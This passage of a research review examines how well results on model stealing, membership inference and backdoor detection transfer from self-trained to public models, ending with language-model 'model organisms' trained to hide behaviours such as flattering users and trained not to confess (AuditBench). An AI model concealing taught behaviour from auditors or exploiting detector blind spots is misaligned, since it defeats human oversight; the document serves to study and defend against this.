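If this is right, attack success rises with target accuracy when accuracy is low, then levels off or falls when accuracy is high. Researchers who tested only inaccurate targets would see only the rise and expect the attack to work best on the most accurate models. The problem is again a lack of overlap between the models tested and the models of interest, and extrapolating would get even the direction of the trend wrong.

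The value of 0.998 means that the points lie close to a line, but it doesn't show how many independent models there are. If many checkpoints in the cluster came from the same few papers, for example, the evidence would be weaker than it appears.

Zhang and colleagues infer a similar positive trend for the self-trained targets in an earlier study of model stealing, which used five network designs and four datasets. This evidence is more relevant to the question because those researchers trained their models for attack experiments. But pooling datasets can reverse a trend. In SecurityNet, SVHN models are both more accurate and easier to steal than ImageNet models, so the relationship between accuracy and ease of stealing is positive across datasets even though it is negative within each one. If the earlier study's correlation combines its four datasets, it may reflect differences between them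 more than how well the researchers trained their targets.

### When better targets are easier to copy

*Attackers Can Do Better* reports a different trend at high accuracy. Oliynyk and colleagues trained three CIFAR-10 targets and attacked each in 180 ways. Their results for pretrained ResNet-18 surrogates with 45,000 queries were:

| Target | Target accuracy | Attack accuracy | Attack agreement |
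|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet (a small network) | 91.8% | 95.3% | 91.7% |
| ResNet-34 from scratch | 93.6% | 95.3% | 93.4% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 97.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% |

Attack accuracy hardly changed, while agreement rose with the target's accuracy. Agreement rose because surrogates learn a target's correct answers more easily than its mistakes, and a more accurate target makes fewer mistakes. When the surrogate had the same design as the target, it reproduced 95% to 98% of the correct answers but only 21% to 51% of the incorrect ones. This difference had little effect in SecurityNet because its surrogates also failed to learn many of the correct answers.

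Weak surrogates in the same study behaved more like those in SecurityNet. Oliynyk and colleagues trained SimpleNet surrogates from scratch on 45,000 computer-generated images. Agreement with the target was 68% for each of the two targets trained from scratch but 51% for the pretrained one, which was the most accurate. The direction of the trend seems to depend on the attacker's strength and on which outcome researchers measure. But three targets are too few to separate the effect of accuracy from that of pretraining. Running a stronger attack on SecurityNet's 389 models would be a better test.

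### Larger surrogates

Zhang and colleagues then replaced ResNet-18 with WRN-50, a much larger network. Attack accuracy fell by 5.8% on SVHN, 29.0% on CIFAR-10 and 47.3% on CIFAR-100. This reverses the ranking from earlier research, in which at least some surrogates benefited from pretraining (see the previous section).

Oliynyk and colleagues found that the better surrogate for the same self-trained target depended on the number of queries. Against the pretrained ResNet-34, a ResNet-18 surrogate agreed with the target slightly more often than a ResNet-34 surrogate after 1,000 queries (82.7% compared with 81.8%), but less often after 45,000 (95.4% compared with 96.8%). They also cite three earlier papers in which more complex surrogates did worse. The reversal therefore occurs on self-trained models as well as public ones. It appears when the surrogate is large for the amount of data it learns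 from, so researchers should report the ranking for several query budgets.

### How well membership inference worked

In the membership inference experiments, the attacker knew some of the target model's training images and used the dataset's official test images as non-members. Zhang and colleagues tried three kinds of attack. The simplest attack labels an image a member if the target model classifies it correctly. The second uses a score called modified entropy, which is low when the model is confident in the correct class and high when it is confident in a wrong one. In the third, the attacker trains a small neural network to recognise members from the probabilities the target model assigns to each class.

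For the simplest attack, the AUC follows directly from the overfitting level. The attack recognises a share of members equal to the training accuracy and mislabels a share of non-members equal to the test accuracy. Its AUC is therefore

0.5 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2.

Against a model with an overfitting level of ten points, the attack has an AUC of 0.55, whoever trained the model. Researchers can make the same calculation for any classifier whose overfitting level they know, and Zhang and colleagues found that the attack's performance followed overfitting closely on nearly all datasets. But this attack is usually weaker than the other two.

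On CIFAR-10 and SVHN models, the modified entropy attack, whose AUCs are in the first table above, did only slightly better than guessing, and the neural network attack usually did no better. Earlier researchers had obtained much higher scores on the same datasets. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the public models' higher accuracy and lower overfitting. Their explanation is more convincing because their attacker had real training images, which would normally raise its scores, while earlier attackers often had only shadow models.

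Many published targets overfit heavily, so the condition that the sample and the population have the same mix of models fails here. Researchers could in principle adjust for this if the level of overfitting captures the relevant difference between the two.

*Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports a similar result for a public image generator. Existing attacks did about as well as guessing on released versions of Stable Diffusion. Other experiments used versions fine-tuned for the study, one of them on 416 images for 15,000 steps, so that the model saw each image about 36 times. That much repetition makes it easier for a model to memorise its training data. These results come from one family of models, not a large survey like SecurityNet.

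### Stronger attacks on better-trained models

The low scores on public CIFAR-10 models don't show that these models are safe, because SecurityNet's attacks are fairly simple. Jebreel and colleagues compared LiRA, using 256 shadow models, with a simple attack that applies one threshold to all images. They tested CIFAR-10 targets trained in three ways:

| Training | Test accuracy | Overfitting level | LiRA AUC | Simple attack AUC |
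|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 6.3 points | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| More precautions against overfitting | 94.1% | 4.7 points | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| The same precautions plus pretraining | 97.0% | 1.7 points | 0.57 | 0.53 |

On the targets with more precautions, the simple attack scored 0.56, almost the same as the modified entropy attack scored on SecurityNet's CIFAR-10 models. But LiRA scored 0.66 on the same targets. Public models that look nearly safe in SecurityNet may therefore be noticeably vulnerable to a stronger attack. However, LiRA needs shadow models trained much like the target, and the attacker may not know how the developer of a public checkpoint trained it.

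The table also supports the idea that overfitting inflates published scores. All the targets were self-trained, yet LiRA's AUC fell by 0.10 when the researchers took more precautions, with no loss of test accuracy. The share of members that LiRA recognised while mislabelling one non-member in a thousand fell more sharply, from 10.3% to 2.7%, and to 0.5% with pretraining. Researchers can therefore make self-trained targets more realistic without using public checkpoints. The pretrained targets also had a different network design, so pretraining may not be the only reason for the drop to 0.5%.

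An attacker also has to choose a threshold, and the AUC doesn't measure how well that choice works. Jebreel and colleagues chose the threshold on the shadow models, as a real attacker would have to. These shadow models are in effect a self-trained sample, and the threshold has to transfer from them to the target. On the CIFAR-10 targets with more precautions, a threshold meant to mislabel one non-member in 100,000 mislabelled an average of 33 in 100,000. If 1% of the candidates are members, only about 67% of those the attack labels as members really are. The threshold transferred poorly even though the researchers had trained the shadow models and the targets in the same way.

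### How much overfitting explains

Zhang and colleagues call the overfitting level the primary indicator of vulnerability to membership inference. Overfitting clearly matters across datasets, but among benchmark models trained on the same dataset, its correlation with the AUC was weak, at 0.204 on CIFAR-10 and 0.247 on ImageNet. A linear relationship with overfitting therefore accounts for only about 4% and 6% of the variation in AUC. For CIFAR-10 benchmark and security models together, the correlation was 0.609, which accounts for about 37% of the variation. The benchmark models' smaller spread in overfitting may explain some of this difference.

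A low overfitting level is therefore only limited reassurance for the owner of a public CIFAR-10 model. One plot shows the bird models with overfitting levels between −0.72 and −0.64, which would mean they were far more accurate on new images than on their training images. This is almost certainly an error, so we can't use the plot to tell how overfitting affects those models.

The overfitting level may be a weak guide because it counts only whether answers are right. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 on training images and 0.7 on test images. It classifies both correctly, so its overfitting level is zero, but an attacker can easily tell the two groups apart. Jebreel and colleagues therefore recommend the loss ratio, which is the average loss on test images divided by that on training images. The ratio was 71 for the standard CIFAR-10 targets and fell to 1.9 with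 more precautions, while the overfitting level fell only from 6.3 to 4.7 points.

The loss ratio is also an imperfect guide. On CIFAR-100, the targets with more precautions had a loss ratio of 1.50 and a LiRA AUC of 0.75, while the pretrained targets had a higher ratio, 1.84, but a lower AUC, 0.68. In this comparison, the overfitting level ranked the targets in the same order as the AUC, at 11.5 points for those with more precautions and 9.2 for the pretrained ones. Researchers who want to adjust a membership result would benefit from recording both measures.

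### Rankings of membership inference attacks

The gain from using only the three highest probabilities, described in the previous section, changes the ranking of methods. The likely cause is the size of the attacker's network. Its first layer has 64 neurons, so the attacker has to learn 64,000 weights in that layer when the input is all 1,000 ImageNet probabilities, but only 192 when it is the top three. For a model with ten classes, using all the probabilities requires 640 weights, which is still easy to learn.

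On ImageNet, the neural network attack did worse than modified entropy when given all the class probabilities, but about as well when given only the top three. Researchers who tried only the full version would have wrongly concluded that modified entropy is the better kind of attack. As with the level of stealing, researchers can't reweight results from models with ten classes to cover models with 1,000.

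The number of training images per class can also affect rankings. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) tested several attacks on pretrained models fine-tuned on a few images per class. The table shows the median share of members that three of the attacks recognised while mislabelling one non-member in a thousand as a member. RMIA is another attack based on shadow models, and ML-Leaks uses a small neural network.

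| Training images per class | LiRA | RMIA | ML-Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 84% | 92% | 7% |
| 16 | 54% | 50% | 1% |
| 32 | 39% | 32% | 0% |

RMIA leads with 8 images per class and LiRA with 16 or 32, although the results vary so much that these leads are uncertain. Both clearly beat ML-Leaks throughout, even though success rates fall steeply as the number of images per class rises. LiRA's lead over ML-Leaks shrinks from 77 to 39 points. But if the attacks are allowed to mislabel one non-member in ten, the same lead grows from 2 to 64 points, because LiRA and ML-Leaks both recognise nearly every member with 8 images per class. Whether a new attack's advantage shrinks on harder targets can therefore depend on the score researchers choose.

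### Inaccurate models that look safe

On CIFAR-10, the less accurate cluster of security models had lower membership AUCs than benchmark models with similar levels of overfitting. The more accurate security models didn't show this difference. Zhang and colleagues warn that researchers who use poorly trained targets could underestimate the risk.

Reweighting by overfitting level assumes that models with the same overfitting level are equally vulnerable, whether they come from the sample or the population. That assumption fails here, which is a separate problem from an unrepresentative mix of models. If researchers matched these security models to public checkpoints on overfitting alone, the adjusted AUC would still be too low.

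Heavy overfitting in self-trained targets makes a membership attack look too strong. The attack looks too weak on targets in the less accurate cluster, possibly because inaccurate models are less confident on their training images, which the loss ratio would show. A paper whose targets are both heavily overfitted and in that cluster may overstate or understate the risk, and readers can't tell which from the accuracy figures alone.

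### Poor tuning or adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues suspect that both unusual results, the positive trend in stealing and the low membership scores, arise because researchers didn't train the models to their full potential. But most of SecurityNet's security models come from research on adversarial examples, and none come from papers on model stealing or membership inference. Many of the inaccurate models may have undergone adversarial training, in which developers add slightly altered images to the training data. This usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images somewhat, however carefully the developers tune the model. One of the two papers that Zhang and colleagues cite as examples of limited tuning is itself about adversarial training.

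Adversarial training can also change an attack's success without reducing the target model's accuracy. Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, stole SVHN models trained with and without altered images. All the targets were 96% to 97% accurate. With 15,000 queries, the surrogate of the ordinary target reached 57.2%, and that of one adversarially trained target reached 65.4%. With 50,000 queries the difference was smaller, 84.3% compared with at most 86.8%. The training method is therefore an effect modifier in its own right, and accuracy is not a proxy for it.

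This is consistent with the high attack agreement of many models in the inaccurate cluster, meaning that the surrogates copied them well. But it doesn't explain the cluster's low accuracy, because Khaled and colleagues' adversarially trained targets lost no accuracy. Their method created the altered images once and then retrained the model on the enlarged dataset, which may be milder than creating new altered images throughout training.

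The membership inference results fit less well. Khaled and colleagues cite earlier research in which adversarially trained models were more vulnerable to membership inference than ordinary ones, but SecurityNet's inaccurate models appeared less vulnerable. Either most models in the cluster weren't adversarially trained, or the result depends on the attack or on comparing models at equal overfitting. Zhang and colleagues recorded each model's dataset, size and year, among other properties, but not whether it was adversarially trained, so we can't tell from the published labels which explanation is right.

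The shortage of training data mentioned earlier may also contribute to the low accuracy of the targets in attack papers. These targets averaged 69.0% on CIFAR-100, 9.5 points below the benchmark models. Jebreel and colleagues got 69.3% from CIFAR-100 models trained on about half of the dataset, and 68.2% with more precautions against overfitting. So setting aside half of the data could account for most of the gap, and pretraining, which raised the accuracy to 83.6%, could more than close it.

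Researchers could separate the effects of tuning and adversarial training by training the same network in four ways, with careful or minimal tuning and ordinary or adversarial training, and running the same attacks on all four. If the positive trend and the low membership scores appeared only with minimal tuning, Zhang and colleagues would be right. If they appeared only with adversarial training, the inaccurate cluster would be weak evidence about the ordinary self-trained targets in papers on stealing and membership inference.

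## Backdoor detection on public models presumed clean

Zhang and colleagues also ran three backdoor detectors on SecurityNet's benchmark models. Because they presumed these models were clean, their results measure only false alarms.

### How Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues treat a backdoor as a shortcut. A picture of a dog normally has to change a lot before a clean model classifies it as a bird. If the model has a backdoor with "bird" as its target class, adding the trigger to any picture is enough. The smallest change that makes the model classify every picture as a bird is therefore no larger than the trigger, which attackers keep small to avoid notice.

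The detector's user knows neither the trigger nor the target class, so the detector tries each class in turn. It looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m, and applies them to each image x:

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ.

The pattern replaces each pixel where the mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0. The search adjusts the pattern and the mask until the model puts nearly all images into the chosen class, while keeping the mask as small as possible. A model with ten classes therefore yields ten candidate triggers.

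The last step is to check whether one candidate is much smaller than the rest. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the calculation, which uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the sizes from their own median:

anomaly index = (median size − smallest size) / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. According to *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), users take an index above 2 as evidence of a backdoor, with 95% confidence.

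Suppose that nine candidates have sizes of 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80 pixels, and the tenth has 30. The median is 69 and the MAD is 6.5, so the index is 39 / 9.64, or 4.0. If the tenth candidate had 48 pixels, the index would be 2.2, and the detector would still report a backdoor, even though the candidate is only 30% smaller than the median. The index measures how much one class differs from the others, so the detector would not flag a model with equally tiny triggers for all ten classes.

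### How STRIP and NEO check inputs

STRIP and NEO look for triggers in a model's input images. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) overlays other pictures on an input image and records the model's predictions. These predictions vary across overlays for an ordinary image, but tend to stay on the attacker's class if the image contains a trigger. STRIP therefore treats low entropy in the predictions as a sign of a trigger.

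NEO covers small regions of an image with the image's dominant colour. If this changes the model's prediction, the region may contain a trigger, so NEO pastes the region's original pixels onto other test images. If the model then misclassifies more than 80% of them, NEO reports a backdoor.

### False alarms on SecurityNet

Zhang and colleagues obtained these false positive rates, with running times for one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10:

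| Detector | CIFAR-10 models | SVHN models | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 20.9% | 13.7% | 802 seconds |
| STRIP | 0% | 0% | 32 seconds |
| NEO | 0% | 0% | 18 seconds |

Neural Cleanse is slow because it repeats its search for every class. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it would take at least 100 times as long as with ten, or about 22 hours for one small network. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested only CIFAR-10 and SVHN models, and the rates may not hold for models with more than ten classes.

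Zhang and colleagues say that Neural Cleanse's rates greatly exceed those in the original experiments. This looks like a defence that works on self-trained models and fails on public ones, but the threshold itself may explain much of it. The 95% confidence applies to one class. If the trigger sizes in a clean model follow a normal distribution, any one class has about a 2.3% chance of lying more than two standard deviations below the middle. The chance that at least one of ten classes does so is

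1 − 0.977^10 ≈ 21%.

This is close to the 20.9% on CIFAR-10. The match is partly luck, since trigger sizes need not follow a normal distribution and ten values give only a rough estimate of their spread. The SVHN rate is lower, but the calculation still suggests that Neural Cleanse would often raise false alarms on clean models with ten classes, whoever trained them.

A small test could easily miss a false positive rate of 20.9%. Wang and colleagues tried their method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and two kinds of face recognition. If that were the true rate, a test with one clean model for each of these four tasks would still produce no false alarms 39% of the time (0.791^4). Researchers could test whether the high rate is specific to public models by training a few hundred clean CIFAR-10 models themselves and running Neural Cleanse on them with the same settings.

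STRIP's result is hard to compare with the original one because the two measure different things. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) follows the original STRIP paper in setting the threshold so that the detector rejects 1% of clean images. At that threshold, STRIP would reject about 20 of the 2,000 images that Zhang and colleagues used, but Zhang and colleagues report that it rejected none, so their threshold was presumably stricter. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more triggers through.

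### When backdoors are rare

A false positive rate of 20.9% matters more when few models have backdoors. Suppose one public model in 1,000 has a backdoor and Neural Cleanse detects every backdoor. Among 1,000 models, it would raise one true alarm and 999 × 0.209 ≈ 209 false ones. An alarm would raise the probability of a backdoor from 0.1% to only about 0.5%. At the SVHN rate, there would be 137 false alarms for each true one.

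Nobody knows what share of public models have backdoors, and it probably depends on the source. If one in ten models from some disreputable source had a backdoor, about 35% of the detector's alarms would be correct. The detector could then be useful for screening that source but nearly useless for screening a well-known software library, even with the same error rates.

If backdoors affect one model in 1,000, a detector's false positive rate must be about 0.1% or lower for half of its alarms to be true. When a detector raises no alarms on n independent clean models, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3 / n, at 95% confidence. Even if Zhang and colleagues had tested all 665 benchmark models without a false alarm, the rate could still be as high as 0.45%, which would mean four or five false alarms for each true one. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean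 models with no false alarms, and more if many of the models were variants of one another.

### What clean models cannot show

The false positive rates of zero for STRIP and NEO don't show that either detector works, because a detector that never raises an alarm would also have a rate of zero. Both detectors also received only clean images, which contain no trigger, so even a model with a backdoor would probably have passed this test. For the same reason, an owner who has only clean images can't use STRIP or NEO to find out whether a downloaded model is safe. Neural Cleanse is at least designed to answer that question, because it searches for a trigger.

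Neural Cleanse's detection rate on public models with real backdoors is unknown. If it caught only half of them, the base-rate example would have 418 false alarms for each backdoor it caught. There are two reasons to expect it to miss some. Wang and colleagues assume that attackers target only a minority of classes, since otherwise no class would stand out. *Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that the search can get stuck before it finds the trigger, even for the simple patches that Neural Cleanse was designed to detect.

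Zhang and colleagues checked their assumption that the models were clean by looking at the triggers Neural Cleanse found. The mask clearly showed the digit 8 in one SVHN model, and the outline of a bird for the bird class in one CIFAR-10 model. Replacing most of an image with a bird changes what the image shows, so these are not hidden triggers. *Pick your Poison* reports a similar case with a class that the researchers knew was not poisoned. Neural Cleanse produced a shape resembling an airplane, and the model classified it as an airplane.

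This check is convincing for the models that Neural Cleanse flagged, but it doesn't cover the others. If Neural Cleanse had missed a backdoor in a public model, Zhang and colleagues would have counted the result as a true negative.

### Backdoor-like flaws in clean models

Some alarms on clean models may point to real weaknesses. Tao and colleagues downloaded 56 normally trained models, including 20 ImageNet classifiers, 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers and 14 text classifiers, and searched them for what they call natural backdoors. These are fixed changes that make a model misclassify most inputs, although a person would still recognise the original class. The team accepted a change only if it was no larger than the triggers that attackers plant.

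They found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every model. In one ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the image caused the network to misclassify 94% of the 50,000 validation images as a single wrong class. On the CIFAR-10 models, the best patch for each model succeeded on 76% to 96% of test images. An attacker could exploit such a backdoor without tampering with the model.

An alarm about a natural backdoor is false if the owner wants to know whether somebody tampered with the model, but correct if the owner wants to know whether an attacker can control the model's answers with a small patch. In the second case, the 20.9% might include some correct warnings, although the bird and the digit 8 would not count, because a person would see the change too.

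The same objection applies to some of the 315. One type of trigger replaces half of an image with half of an image from another class, and it succeeded on nearly 100% of images. A person might well hesitate to classify an image that is half car and half airplane.

Natural backdoors don't explain why Neural Cleanse flags some clean models and not others. Tao and colleagues found an effective patch for all 20 of their CIFAR-10 models, whereas Neural Cleanse flagged only about a fifth of SecurityNet's. Its anomaly index depends on differences between classes, so a model that is equally vulnerable in every class can pass. Neural Cleanse found only 24 of the 315 natural backdoors, and the best other existing scanner that Tao and colleagues tried found 65. A model that passes may therefore still be easy to exploit.

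These flaws are also unlikely to be unique to public models. Tao and colleagues built triggers on three CIFAR-10 networks and tested them on other networks trained on the same data. Most triggers still succeeded more than 70% of the time, and Tao and colleagues concluded that the dataset was the main cause of the flaws. A new model that a researcher trains on CIFAR-10 is therefore likely to have similar flaws.

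Tao and colleagues also tested STRIP on images containing natural triggers, using 20 downloaded ImageNet models. For patch-like triggers that work on every class, STRIP missed fewer than 20% of the images on only three models. For triggers that change the style of the whole image, it didn't protect any model. Natural triggers are probably harder for STRIP to detect than planted ones, because they exploit features that the model also uses for ordinary images. But the result shows that a zero false positive rate is little evidence that a defence can detect triggers.

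### Detectors and unfamiliar models in TrojAI

Researchers can measure both kinds of error if they know which models have backdoors. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, took this approach in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. Testers trained large sets of models and planted backdoors in some of them. Research teams then submitted detectors over many rounds, and the testers ran these on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

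The testers took the detectors from each of three image classification rounds and ran them on the models from the other two rounds. Several detectors that did well in their own round did poorly in the others. No detector from the December 2020 round did well on the February 2021 models. One team's February detectors also worked on earlier models, so experience with more kinds of models seems to help. But that team could learn from the earlier rounds, so this was an easier test than running a detector on models made after it.

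All these models came from one programme and performed the same general task, so public checkpoints may well differ from them more than the rounds differed from each other. Reese and colleagues also found that many detectors still worked when the architecture and source dataset changed, but were extremely sensitive to learning rate, training length and model accuracy. Self-trained and public models often differ in these respects, which is a reason to doubt that detection results will transfer from one to the other.

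False alarms were concentrated in particular models. In nine of the first 12 rounds, at least half of the teams' best detectors misjudged the same 4–14% of clean models. These models had often undergone stronger adversarial training than other clean models. In one round, half of them came from one of 11 datasets, but no property distinguished them consistently. A false positive rate therefore depends on the mix of clean models. For example, if heavily adversarially trained models are rarer among public checkpoints than in TrojAI, the TrojAI rate may overestimate false positives on public checkpoints.

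Reese and colleagues then asked whether natural flaws had caused these errors. They searched traffic-sign recognition models for small patches like the planted triggers. Excluding patches that reproduced a planted trigger, none succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers almost always worked. They concluded that natural flaws were not distorting the programme's scores. But in this round the detectors had commonly misjudged only one of 108 clean models, so there was little for natural flaws to explain. Elsewhere in the report, they say such flaws often did lead to false alarms.

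The choice of backdoored models can also make a detector look better than it is. In one round with language models, the testers included a backdoored model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams separated these models from clean ones perfectly (AUC 1.0). On models with less reliable triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. This is a failure of overlap, since the official test had no weak backdoors. However, in an earlier round on question answering, the median loss in AUC on weaker backdoors was less than 0.05, so weak backdoors aren't always harder to find.

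Planting backdoors in a pretrained network gives researchers a realistic model with known backdoors. A 2024 competition did this with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The organisers fine-tuned it to contain 16 backdoors, and contestants tried to reconstruct the triggers clearly enough for people to recognise them. Using an entry from the TrojAI testers, 82% of survey participants picked out a smiley face and 92% a clownfish from eight options. For two triggers that changed the picture's texture, only 5% chose correctly, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. However, the contestants knew that the model had backdoors, so the competition did not test whether they could tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

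Many TrojAI detectors also learned from reference sets of clean and backdoored models supplied by the programme. Someone who downloads a single checkpoint rarely has such a set. If they train their own reference models, the detector's threshold has to transfer from those models to the public one, as in membership inference with shadow models. Most teams adapted their methods to work with fewer examples, but Reese and colleagues still describe detection "in the wild" as under-explored.

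## Language models trained by researchers as test cases

Membership inference has been much less successful on large language models than on image classifiers. This is probably because developers usually train a language model for about one epoch on a huge collection of text, whereas they typically train an image classifier on each image dozens of times.

### Attacks on public language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss on a passage is low if it predicts the passage well. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on Pythia, a family of public language models. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, a public text collection with separate training and test sets, so the researchers knew which passages were members of the training set. The simplest attack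 used the loss. Another subtracted a second model's loss on the same passage, because some passages are easy for any model to predict.

No attack had an AUC above 0.56 on passages from the whole Pile, even against the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters. When Duan and colleagues tested individual sources in the Pile, only code from GitHub gave AUCs above 0.6.

They suggest that a model memorises little when it trains on a huge amount of text only once. To test this, they attacked other public models trained for different numbers of epochs, and the AUC rose with the number of epochs. Non-members also resemble members. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia article outside the training data also appeared in the training data.

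Earlier researchers had mostly attacked classifiers, or language models trained for more than ten epochs. Their samples contained hardly any models trained for a single epoch, so their high attack scores were weak evidence about public language models. But the five attacks that Duan and colleagues ran on Pythia were fairly weak. They didn't run LiRA, because it requires many models similar to the target.

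### Stronger attacks on purpose-trained models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA. They trained over 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on text from the web. They used 128 shadow models for each target. In the main experiment, they trained every model for one epoch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget.

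| Parameters | LiRA AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

These results show that a strong attack can beat guessing on a language model trained in a typical way. They are less useful for predicting how well the attack would work on a particular public checkpoint. The attack's AUC neither rises nor falls steadily with model size, so researchers can't extrapolate to models with many billions of parameters.

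Training details also affect the results. In another experiment, a model with 140 million parameters had an AUC of only 0.573 after one epoch, which Hayes and colleagues attribute to a different learning rate. That drop of 0.11 is more than two thirds of the range in the table, so some of the differences between sizes may have little to do with size. When the researchers trained models of different sizes on the same amount of text, larger models were consistently more vulnerable.

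Repetition raised the AUC on both purpose-trained and public models, so its effect transfers better than the scores do. The 140-million-parameter model reached an AUC of 0.797 after ten epochs. A smaller model had an AUC of 0.620 after one epoch on a full dataset but 0.744 after two epochs on half of it, although it processed the same amount of text both times. Anyone who fine-tunes a public model on a small set of private records for several epochs therefore can't rely on the low scores from single-epoch training.

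Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what weaker attacks could achieve in the same setting. A public checkpoint is a harder target for most attackers because they could not afford to train 128 similar models.

Successful membership inference also doesn't imply that an attacker can recover the text. Of the 1,000 passages that LiRA most confidently labelled as members, 713 were members. But an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to be 90% confident of reproducing even the easiest of these to extract.

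### Differences in date that look like success

When developers don't disclose their training data, researchers often treat text from before the model's training cutoff as members of the training set and later text as non-members. Researchers who did this reported AUCs of around 0.8 on public language models.

Duan and colleagues showed how a difference in date can produce such a score. They kept the Pythia models, the attacks and the Wikipedia members, which dated from before March 2020, but replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The AUC of the attack that subtracts a second model's loss rose sharply:

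| Pythia model | Non-members from the same period | Later non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 0.515 | 0.602 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.544 | 0.705 |
| 12 billion | 0.579 | 0.796 |

The later articles covered new people and events, and only about 14% of their seven-word sequences occurred in the training data. The model therefore predicted them less well, and the attack correctly labelled them as non-members. But the attack was partly detecting the articles' dates, so it would probably also label an old article as a member even if the developers had left it out of the training data.

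Duan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the earlier experiments exactly, so they don't know how much of the earlier success came from differences in the texts' dates. Telling old text from new isn't evidence that a model has memorised particular documents, though it may be useful in practice.

Researchers who switch from self-trained to public models can thus gain external validity but lose internal validity. With a self-trained model, they can split the text at random, so members and non-members don't differ in date. Pythia allows a fair comparison on public models, but researchers choose it because its training data is public, and most downloads in 2025 were of models whose training data is not public.

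### Model organisms and the way researchers train them

Researchers who audit language models look for hidden behaviour, such as a political bias. To test their methods, they need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. They usually make a model organism, a language model trained to show a chosen behaviour. The term comes from biology, where researchers study fruit flies and mice partly because they are easy to keep.

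The usual method is narrow fine-tuning, training an existing model on a small range of data that contains or describes the behaviour. In *narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum (2025) point out that such training leaves most of the model's other behaviour unspecified. Companies instead train their main models on a broad mixture of data and tasks.

The choice of training method matters even among narrow methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a public model from Meta, to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An AI agent then questioned each model, using various tools,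 and made ten guesses about what behaviour it had been taught.

Averaged over the tools, at least one guess was right in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. The rate was 22.2% for the hardest type, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training.

Tools that inspect or alter a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) raised the agent's success on the easiest type of organism from 40.2% to 46.9%. The same tools lowered it by three to four percentage points on organisms with the stronger training against confession. Researchers who tested only the easiest type would therefore recommend tools that hinder the agent on harder ones. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which type best resembles future frontier models.

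### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, investigated why some organisms are easy to audit. They ran a model on 10,000 random web texts before and after narrow fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference

δ = activation after fine-tuning − activation before.

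They then translated δ into the words it most resembled. They also steered the model by adding a multiple of δ to its activations while it wrote. One organism had learned false facts about baking cakes. With steering, its answer to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist turned into a cake recipe, although neither the request nor the web texts had anything to do with baking.

Minder and colleagues tested 33 organisms, made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent with this information and a limit of five prompts identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the information did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

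The researchers suspect a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by favouring cake-related text in every context. When they removed this shift from three models, all three got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary web text.

Adding just one unrelated text to the training data for every ten cake documents weakened the traces considerably. When the amounts were equal, the agents rarely worked out more than the general subject, but some models also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none.

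Whether these organisms are representative depends on the target population. A public model fine-tuned on a single subject may well have similar traces, but a general-purpose chat model probably doesn't. Researchers also need the original model to calculate δ, and developers don't always publish it.

### The Model Organism Lottery

An organism may also be easier to audit because it shows its behaviour more often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 organisms from two small public models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, giving each organism one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training until organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often when a prompt gave them the chance.

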